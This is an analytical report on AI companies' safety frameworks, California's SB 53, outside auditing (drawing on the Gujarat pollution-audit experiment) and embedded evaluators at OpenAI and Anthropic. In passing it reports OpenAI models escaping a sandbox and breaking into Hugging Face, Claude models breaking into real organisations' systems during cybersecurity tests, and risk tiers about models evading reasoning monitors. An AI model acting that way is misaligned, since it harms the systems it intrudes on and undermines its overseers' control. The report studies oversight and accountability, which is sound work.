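OpenAI is the best natural test of the two duties. On 28 May 2026, thirteen months after it stopped tracking persuasion, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. It covers the code's four risks, including harmful manipulation.

OpenAI almost certainly brought back persuasion as a risk category because European law requires it to cover named risks. OpenAI had decided to drop the category, and the Preparedness Framework, which it writes for its own purposes, still does not track it. California's SB 53 cannot be the reason, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. Its requirement that a company follow its own framework would have left the category out.

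But the category came back with much less in it.

| | Persuasion, December 2023 | Harmful manipulation, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How persuasive a model is, compared with people | Strategic distortion of behaviour, such as influence operations and election interference |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | None |
| Tests before release | Required, with and without safeguards | None specified |
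| What blocks a release | A score of high or critical with safeguards in place | A risk above "acceptable levels", which OpenAI does not define for manipulation |
| Main safeguard | Hold the model back until the score falls | Monitor its use after release |

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability in some detail for weapons and cyberattack, but gives manipulation only a paragraph. There it calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI gave much the same reason when it dropped persuasion a year earlier. A company could satisfy this part of the document without changing its practices.

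The new document sets no tiers for manipulation, so even a model persuasive enough to swing a national election would not cross any threshold in it. Restoring the category still has some value, because OpenAI has now acknowledged in a legal document that manipulation is a systemic risk. That gives the Commission a basis for asking how OpenAI assesses the risk and why it has no tiers. OpenAI also cannot drop the category again while it follows the code.

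Although Google DeepMind's category is also exploratory, it is more detailed than OpenAI's and includes a threshold that the company tests against. How much OpenAI has to add will depend on what the Commission accepts, and by December 2026 the Commission had been able to fine AI developers for only four months.

### The accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models at that level, and The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place.

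OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that was also capable of long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that capability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

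OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to evade its monitors. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI set out this reading in the safety report for the model it was about to exempt. If the reading changed what the framework required, OpenAI should have published a modified framework with a justification. If it didn't, a company can apparently decide what its promise means once keeping it becomes inconvenient, unless the attorney general is willing to contest that interpretation.

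The second accusation concerned the new document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that The Midas Project had counted at least three violations, covering the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published no risk tiers under that framework for any of these releases, and had reported results under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

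The accusation is weak for three of the four categories. Manipulation has no tiers to report. In cybersecurity and biology, the top two tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can infer that it is in tier 3.

OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and it described three tiers. A model reaches the second if it is roughly as good as a human expert at long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of each assessment it makes under its framework, with the results, by the time it releases the model.

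OpenAI's best defence is that it published the summary under other names. SB 53 allows a company to put its summary inside a larger document, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, along with results from outside testers. Neither the law nor the framework expressly requires OpenAI to print a tier number. But the tiers were supposed to show whether OpenAI thinks Astra can reliably evade its monitors, and readers should not have to infer that from dozens of pages.

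OpenAI did not obviously change its approach afterwards. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still groups capability results by the Preparedness Framework's three categories.

There is no public sign that California has acted on either accusation. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a court counted each of the three later releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for them.

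The year's most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company did not have to tell the state, because SB 53 mostly covers incidents that injure someone or cause a catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the act excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to models that deceive their developer during a test designed to make them do so, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. Even so, the break-in would have been reportable only if it involved such deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would have been difficult to prove.

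A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted the law to require more than reporting.

Most states have no law on AI frameworks, but they do have older laws against misleading customers, and a company that advertises a safety policy it does not follow may break those. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General said 15 states joined the letter.

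SB 53 protects employees who manage safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of these reports and of the incidents that companies disclose. The summaries will tell outsiders slightly more about how the law is working, but they will be anonymous, so they may show that a company broke its framework without identifying the company.

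### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to promise less. On outside assessment, SB 53 requires only that a company describe its approach. "Two outside groups will test every model before release" would meet that requirement, but so would "We may seek outside input," which is almost impossible to break.

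The Frontier Governance Framework supports this objection. OpenAI writes of outside assessment that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards and lets OpenAI judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also omits the promise at the centre of the February dispute, that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI still makes that promise in the Preparedness Framework, but since May it has named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

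Other evidence counts against the objection. OpenAI's tiers for weapons and cyberattack are about as exact as anything it had written before, and it promises to publish a change log with justifications for material updates. Google DeepMind and Anthropic made some of their wording firmer or more exact in 2026. Anthropic's new promise to disclose redactions in its risk reports resembles a duty that SB 53 already imposes on the documents it covers.

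Companies were also making vaguer promises before they faced any penalty under SB 53. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its commitment to test fine-tuned models. A week before California's governor signed the law, Google DeepMind deleted its last remaining sentence about pausing development, although it could see by then that regulation was coming.

The clearest effect of these laws so far is that OpenAI now has two frameworks. The one written for regulators is more general, and the more specific one is voluntary, or at least OpenAI can argue that it is. OpenAI's most exact promises may therefore be the hardest for a state to enforce. OpenAI may not have intended this, since a document meant to satisfy several laws tends to stay close to what they require.

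The attorney general could cite OpenAI's statement that the documents "together describe" its practices, and a court might then read them together. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI left a promise in the Preparedness Framework that it knew it was not following, it could be liable for misleading the public, unless it could show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. It could avoid that risk by deleting the promise, as the large platforms did before their first audits under the disinformation code.

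## Auditors and outside reviewers

California's legislators dropped a requirement for annual outside audits before passing SB 53, so American AI companies still largely decide who checks their safety work and on what terms. In the chemical industry, compulsory certification by outside auditors made no measurable difference, which suggests that hiring an auditor is not enough by itself. The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

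### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The written rules were strict. An auditor could not inspect the same plant more than three years in a row, had to renew its certification every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement.

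Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a common fund, set at 45,000 rupees so that it covered the cost of real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
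- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges repeated some readings there too. Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false passes were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

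Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The drop was modest, but the experiment changed only the auditing, not the limits or penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and without random assignment an auditor could still attract customers by being lenient, even if someone occasionally checked its work. The reforms also relied on a regulator that could fine or close plants. It kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, which is probably why the dirtiest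 plants cut their pollution most.

AI reviewers have a harder job than emissions auditors in one respect. They cannot check an estimate of the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe by repeating a measurement, as a second team can when it measures the same chimney a week later.

### Five questions about a review

The experiment suggests five questions about any outside review. The table gives the answers for the reformed system in Gujarat, the reviews required by version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and a pilot that OpenAI agreed on with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The pilot's terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026.

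| Question | Gujarat | Anthropic | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | The researchers, at random | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI, which must also approve each member of the team |
| Who pays? | A common fund | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing |
| What may the reviewer see? | The plant and its emissions | Nearly all of the unredacted risk report | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
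| Who controls publication? | The auditor reports to the regulator and the plant | Reviewers may publish their disagreements | Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| What follows a bad finding? | The regulator can fine or close the plant | Anthropic's leaders decide | A board committee receives the full findings |

Both companies choose their own reviewers. The trust's approval is a real check on Anthropic, but a reviewer that wants more work or more access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it can do this only while it raises enough money elsewhere.

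The last row is the weakest for both companies. Anthropic's own executives still judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a critical review does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. It is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is at least separate from the staff whose work Transluce is assessing.

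In September 2026, Dario Amodei went further than Anthropic's policy by committing the company to give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He cited the government supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He also thought that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

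The point about authority is stronger, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are also a fair concern, but METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical enough that they don't look like favours to friends.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

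- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
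- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

These are useful subjects, but not all of this work is an audit. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. METR's assignment is closer to an independent inspection because METR can set its own priorities within the run and access that OpenAI has agreed to.

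The assessors have much less access than OpenAI's employees. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees.

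Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI closely controls those conversations. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

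Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain limits on what it can report an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers tell when a report is incomplete. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Another restriction on Transluce may matter more. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the board committee will see some of the most relevant results, but the public will not.

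Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce, whose six-week assessment was due to begin in early December, expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. The second assessment would show whether OpenAI will allow more access than it did in the pilot.

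### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published at least five reviews or assessments of Anthropic in 2026. In several, it agreed with the company's conclusion but thought the argument for it was poor.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

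METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

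This reassurance is weak because it stops applying as the models improve. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent but can't tell whether the report left something out. The engineering colleges in Gujarat, by contrast, went to the plant themselves. Anthropic's August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is even less independent.

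METR had much better access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used extensive internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. The uncertainty is large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

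METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one early-warning indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

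Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt, which mattered most here because doubling the rate of progress is the main test in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A reader could easily have thought the company was comfortably below that threshold.

Understating the acceleration deprived outsiders of an early warning. It did not mean that Anthropic had hidden an immediate danger, because METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low.

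### What readers could not see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was dangerous to publish.

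METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent editing, but METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret that evidence differently but cannot examine it.

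Like METR, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its evidence private, but it can report serious problems to a regulator that can close a plant. METR has to rely mostly on publicity, which works less well when the public can't see the evidence.

### Whether the reviews changed anything

The clearest change in conduct came before METR had reviewed the transcripts. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

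Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer had led the company to recheck its own work, much as the chance of a second reading did for auditors in Gujarat.

Reviews also seem to have affected what Anthropic wrote. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original and one of a later draft, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the draft. METR did the same in May for the report with the survey. In that review, it recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of acceleration. The private version of the August report contained such an indicator, the one METR used to calculate 1.97. Anthropic may have been following METR's advice, though it was already monitoring for signs of acceleration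 in the spring.

The evidence is less clear for the largest decision. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. In the meantime, Cotra (2026) had concluded from the public version, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

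Before METR published its report, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, which suggests that it was reaching the same conclusion independently. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report, so it presumably saw a draft before publication, and METR may have influenced even the earlier warning. Anthropic's stated reasons do not show whether METR influenced its conclusion.

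Anthropic strengthened its monitoring of one model in November, a month after METR had criticised the company's monitoring. No public evidence shows that the criticism prompted the change, or that any of METR's reviews directly stopped a release or a training run.

### The White House accord and a standards body

Outside review has so far depended on each company's own arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

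In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* says the plan also provides for board oversight and leaves room for federal legislation later.

The accord could add the most outside review at companies that have promised little of it. It also partly reverses OpenAI's 2025 retreat from independent audits. But CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the standards are voluntary. A company that ignored them would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law.

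OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can meet the accord even if it chooses the reviewers, can refuse to extend their access, and can redact their reports. Altman's promise in September was considerably more demanding.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. A common standard could stop each company from deciding for itself what counts as an independent audit. Evaluators have begun to write their own standard. Transluce will use AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, which should make them easier to compare with conditions at other companies.

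However, a standard for disclosing conditions does not improve them. The new body could do more if it collected fees from its members, assigned reviewers at random and paid a second team to repeat some of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Its founders would then have to give up choosing their own reviewers, and they would need to avoid the antitrust problems that limited what the chemical association and the banks' climate alliance could demand of their members. The body is still a plan, so each company continues to negotiate with its own reviewers.

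## What predicts that a commitment will be removed

No outside reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop the company from rewriting the promise they are checking. It would therefore be useful to predict which promises will be removed. The table compares eight decisions at AI companies with six older codes or clauses.

| Commitment | Had it begun to cost something? | Had a rival visibly ignored it? | Regulatory threat | Penalty for leaving | Did outsiders verify? | What happened |
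|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persuasion category, 2025 | No, models were one level below a block | No, though Google DeepMind had never promised it | Falling in Washington, rising in Europe | None | No | OpenAI dropped it |
| Anthropic's security against insiders, 2025 | Yes, within eight days | No | The same | None | No | Anthropic narrowed it |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Soon | Not yet, by its own account | Low in Washington, higher in the states and Europe | None | Hardly | Anthropic made it depend on rivals |
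| Google DeepMind's promise of a hold, 2025 | Unclear | No | Falling in Washington, rising in Europe | None | No | Google weakened it, then deleted it |
| Google's ban on weapons work, 2025 | Yes, it ruled out contracts | Yes, others had begun to drop similar bans | Falling | None | No | Google dropped it |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation category, 2025 | Only the cost of tests | Yes, OpenAI had dropped its own | Rising in Europe | Little | No | Google added it |
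| OpenAI's halt at Critical, 2026 | Yes | No | Rising | Little | Partly | OpenAI restricted work but read "halt" loosely |
| Anthropic's delays, 2026 | Yes | No, OpenAI had also paused | Rising | No duty to leave | Partly | Anthropic paused anyway |
| Film ban on drug stories, 1956 | Yes | Yes, United Artists | Falling | Weak after 1948 | Only the industry's own office | The board allowed them on conditions |
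| Comics ban on drug stories, 1971 | Yes | Yes, Marvel | Low | Weak | Only the industry's own office | Publishers allowed them on conditions |
| Responsible Care, 1988 to 2002 | Yes, for members that complied | Yes, but few people could see it | Rising | Slight | No | The text stayed, but members' pollution fell no faster |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Yes, at Peach Bottom | High | Possible loss of insurance | Yes, peers and a federal agency | The standards held |
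| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025 | Mostly legal costs | Yes, six American banks left | Falling on climate, with investigations of members | None | Only whether targets existed | Members loosened the rules, then closed it |
| European disinformation code, 2025 | Soon, with audits months away | Yes, Twitter had left | Rising | Some | Auditors were about to | Platforms dropped 31 percent of measures |

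Every cell is a judgement, and another reader could fill in several differently. All the AI rows come from three companies. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 affected several rows, so those rows are not independent evidence.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. These cases drew attention because the clauses changed, while a clause that stays the same for three years goes unnoticed. Nine of the rows are removals or loosenings, and in six of those the commitment had become burdensome or was about to. If the same was true of two thirds of the clauses that survived, burden would not predict removal or loosening at all. A proper test would list every clause in the early frameworks, have people rate how burdensome each had become without knowing its fate, and then compare how often burdensome and other clauses were removed or loosened. Without such a test, a clear counterexample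 is more informative than another case that fits.

### The cost came due

Anthropic's security standard fits this explanation best. Eight days before the company first had to meet the standard, it narrowed the list of thieves it had to stop.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the worst fit for the expectation that a company will want to amend a rule when it starts to delay an important model. The rule began to delay one in August 2026, but OpenAI kept it and accepted considerable delay, although it did not stop all work on the model.

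A company that finds a commitment burdensome can delete it, reinterpret it or ignore it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for The Midas Project, gives examples of all three. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. Rather than change the framework, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding.

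The burden of keeping a commitment can also affect what a company finds in its tests. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But if that pressure is real, deleting a promise may be better than keeping it and distorting the evidence, since outsiders can at least see a deletion.

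The cost explanation mostly fits even the categories Google DeepMind added. The manipulation category was cheap at the time because it required tests but no very expensive security, and Google needed it anyway to follow the European code. In the same revision, Google deleted its last remaining sentence about pausing development, a commitment that might have stopped a model. The stronger security standard it adopted in April 2026 is harder to explain this way, because it costs money.

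### Rivals did not follow

The film industry's ban on drug stories fits this explanation best. United Artists released a film that broke the rule, large theatre chains showed it, and the industry rewrote the rule a year later. Google DeepMind's manipulation category fits it worst, because Google added the category five months after a rival had dropped its own.

AI companies have usually loosened their promises before a rival did anything to justify it. Anthropic acknowledged this when it ended its pause commitment. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But the exception in Anthropic's old policy required a competitor to have passed a dangerous threshold without safeguards, and a competitor can be moving fast without having done that.

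Expecting competition may be enough to make a company remove a commitment. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their voluntary safety policies once the policies became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. If they are right, a company will loosen its promises when its backers start to worry about rivals, whatever those rivals have done.

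Competition explains the new wording better than it explains the timing of the changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote clauses that make some of their commitments depend on what other developers do.

### Regulatory threat fell

Film is again the best case, because the studios adopted their code to avoid government censorship and loosened it after the Supreme Court made such censorship much harder. Even so, the main revision came four years after the ruling.

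The European platforms are the worst case, because they dropped nearly a third of their measures while the law behind the code was getting stronger. Similarly, Google DeepMind deleted its sentence about a hold a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

The prospect of new regulation gives an industry a reason to promise more, as the film studios did in 1930. But once a law is about to make those promises enforceable, each company has a reason to promise less. Officials also put pressure on the banks by investigating them simply for belonging to a voluntary code. Predicting whether a company will remove a commitment therefore requires considering both how likely regulation is and whether the company would be legally safer with the commitment or without it.

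### The category could not be measured well

Anthropic's sixfold testing margin is the best example of the idea that companies remove commitments that are hard to measure. The company dropped the margin in 2024, and probably nobody could have measured it with confidence. The idea fits fact-checking on the European platforms least well. YouTube and LinkedIn each dropped all 11 of their fact-checking measures, although an auditor could have checked many of them by looking at contracts and counting labels.

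OpenAI most likely removed its persuasion category because it failed the company's criteria on severity, not because persuasion is hard to measure. Google DeepMind added a similar category and labelled it exploratory, which shows that a company can keep a risk in its framework while acknowledging that it is hard to measure.

### The risk moved to another policy

OpenAI's dropping of its persuasion category fits this explanation best, since OpenAI named the other policies that would cover the risk. Google's dropping of its ban on weapons work fits worst. Google replaced the ban with general language about weighing benefits and risks, and the ban was not moved to another policy.

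Even the good fit says little about why OpenAI wanted to move the risk to policies that cannot block a release.

Companies have also used separate documents to keep their detailed promises away from regulators. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI split its commitments in a similar way about five months later.

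### Rules that companies had already missed

Companies often remove rules they have recently failed to follow, a pattern the five explanations leave out. Anthropic relaxed or reworded three of the four rules it admitted missing in its first year. OpenAI dropped promises on fine-tuned models and independent audits that, according to one critic, it had not been keeping. The European platforms dropped some measures that they had not followed for years.

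A dispute at Google in 2026 may be another example. On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new risk assessment after a material improvement. According to Gallagher, Google told The Midas Project that its assessment of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run more safety tests.

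Two months later, Google narrowed the clause so that fewer improvements require a new assessment. No public evidence connects the dispute to the edit, but anyone following the dispute would have known to check that clause.

A company sometimes fails to meet a commitment because it was badly designed, and then removing it is the right decision. Readers can judge this better if the company disclosed the failure before removing the commitment.

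### Two scorecards

Two studies compare many companies. Each gives scores for a single point in time, so neither can test what predicts a removal, but they show where promises are weakest.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

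| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or voiding their pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A pause is the promise that hurts a company most if its rivals keep going, so a retreat by four companies supports the view that competition affects which commitments are removed.

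The charge is weaker against OpenAI than against the others. OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra a month after the index appeared. The institute bases its complaint about OpenAI largely on the company's competitor clause, which concerns safeguards rather than pauses.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework. Both judgements can be right, because a company that starts with strong commitments can weaken them a lot and still have a stronger framework than companies that promised little.

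The graders are not neutral about AI risk. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and one of its lawyers had publicly disputed OpenAI's defence against the first SB 53 accusation. The institute's past donors include Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI received an F. Mistral objected that the grading method penalises companies whose customers can modify their models and add their own safeguards. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

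The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines whether AI companies kept the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, which cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, did the scoring themselves.

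Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. Later signatories may have cared less, but the early ones were also mostly large developers with more staff to write safety documents.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' files from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This work is easy to neglect because it is expensive and outsiders can't see it. However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence. Some of these companies hardly develop their own models, and a company with good security may not want to publish details that could help thieves.

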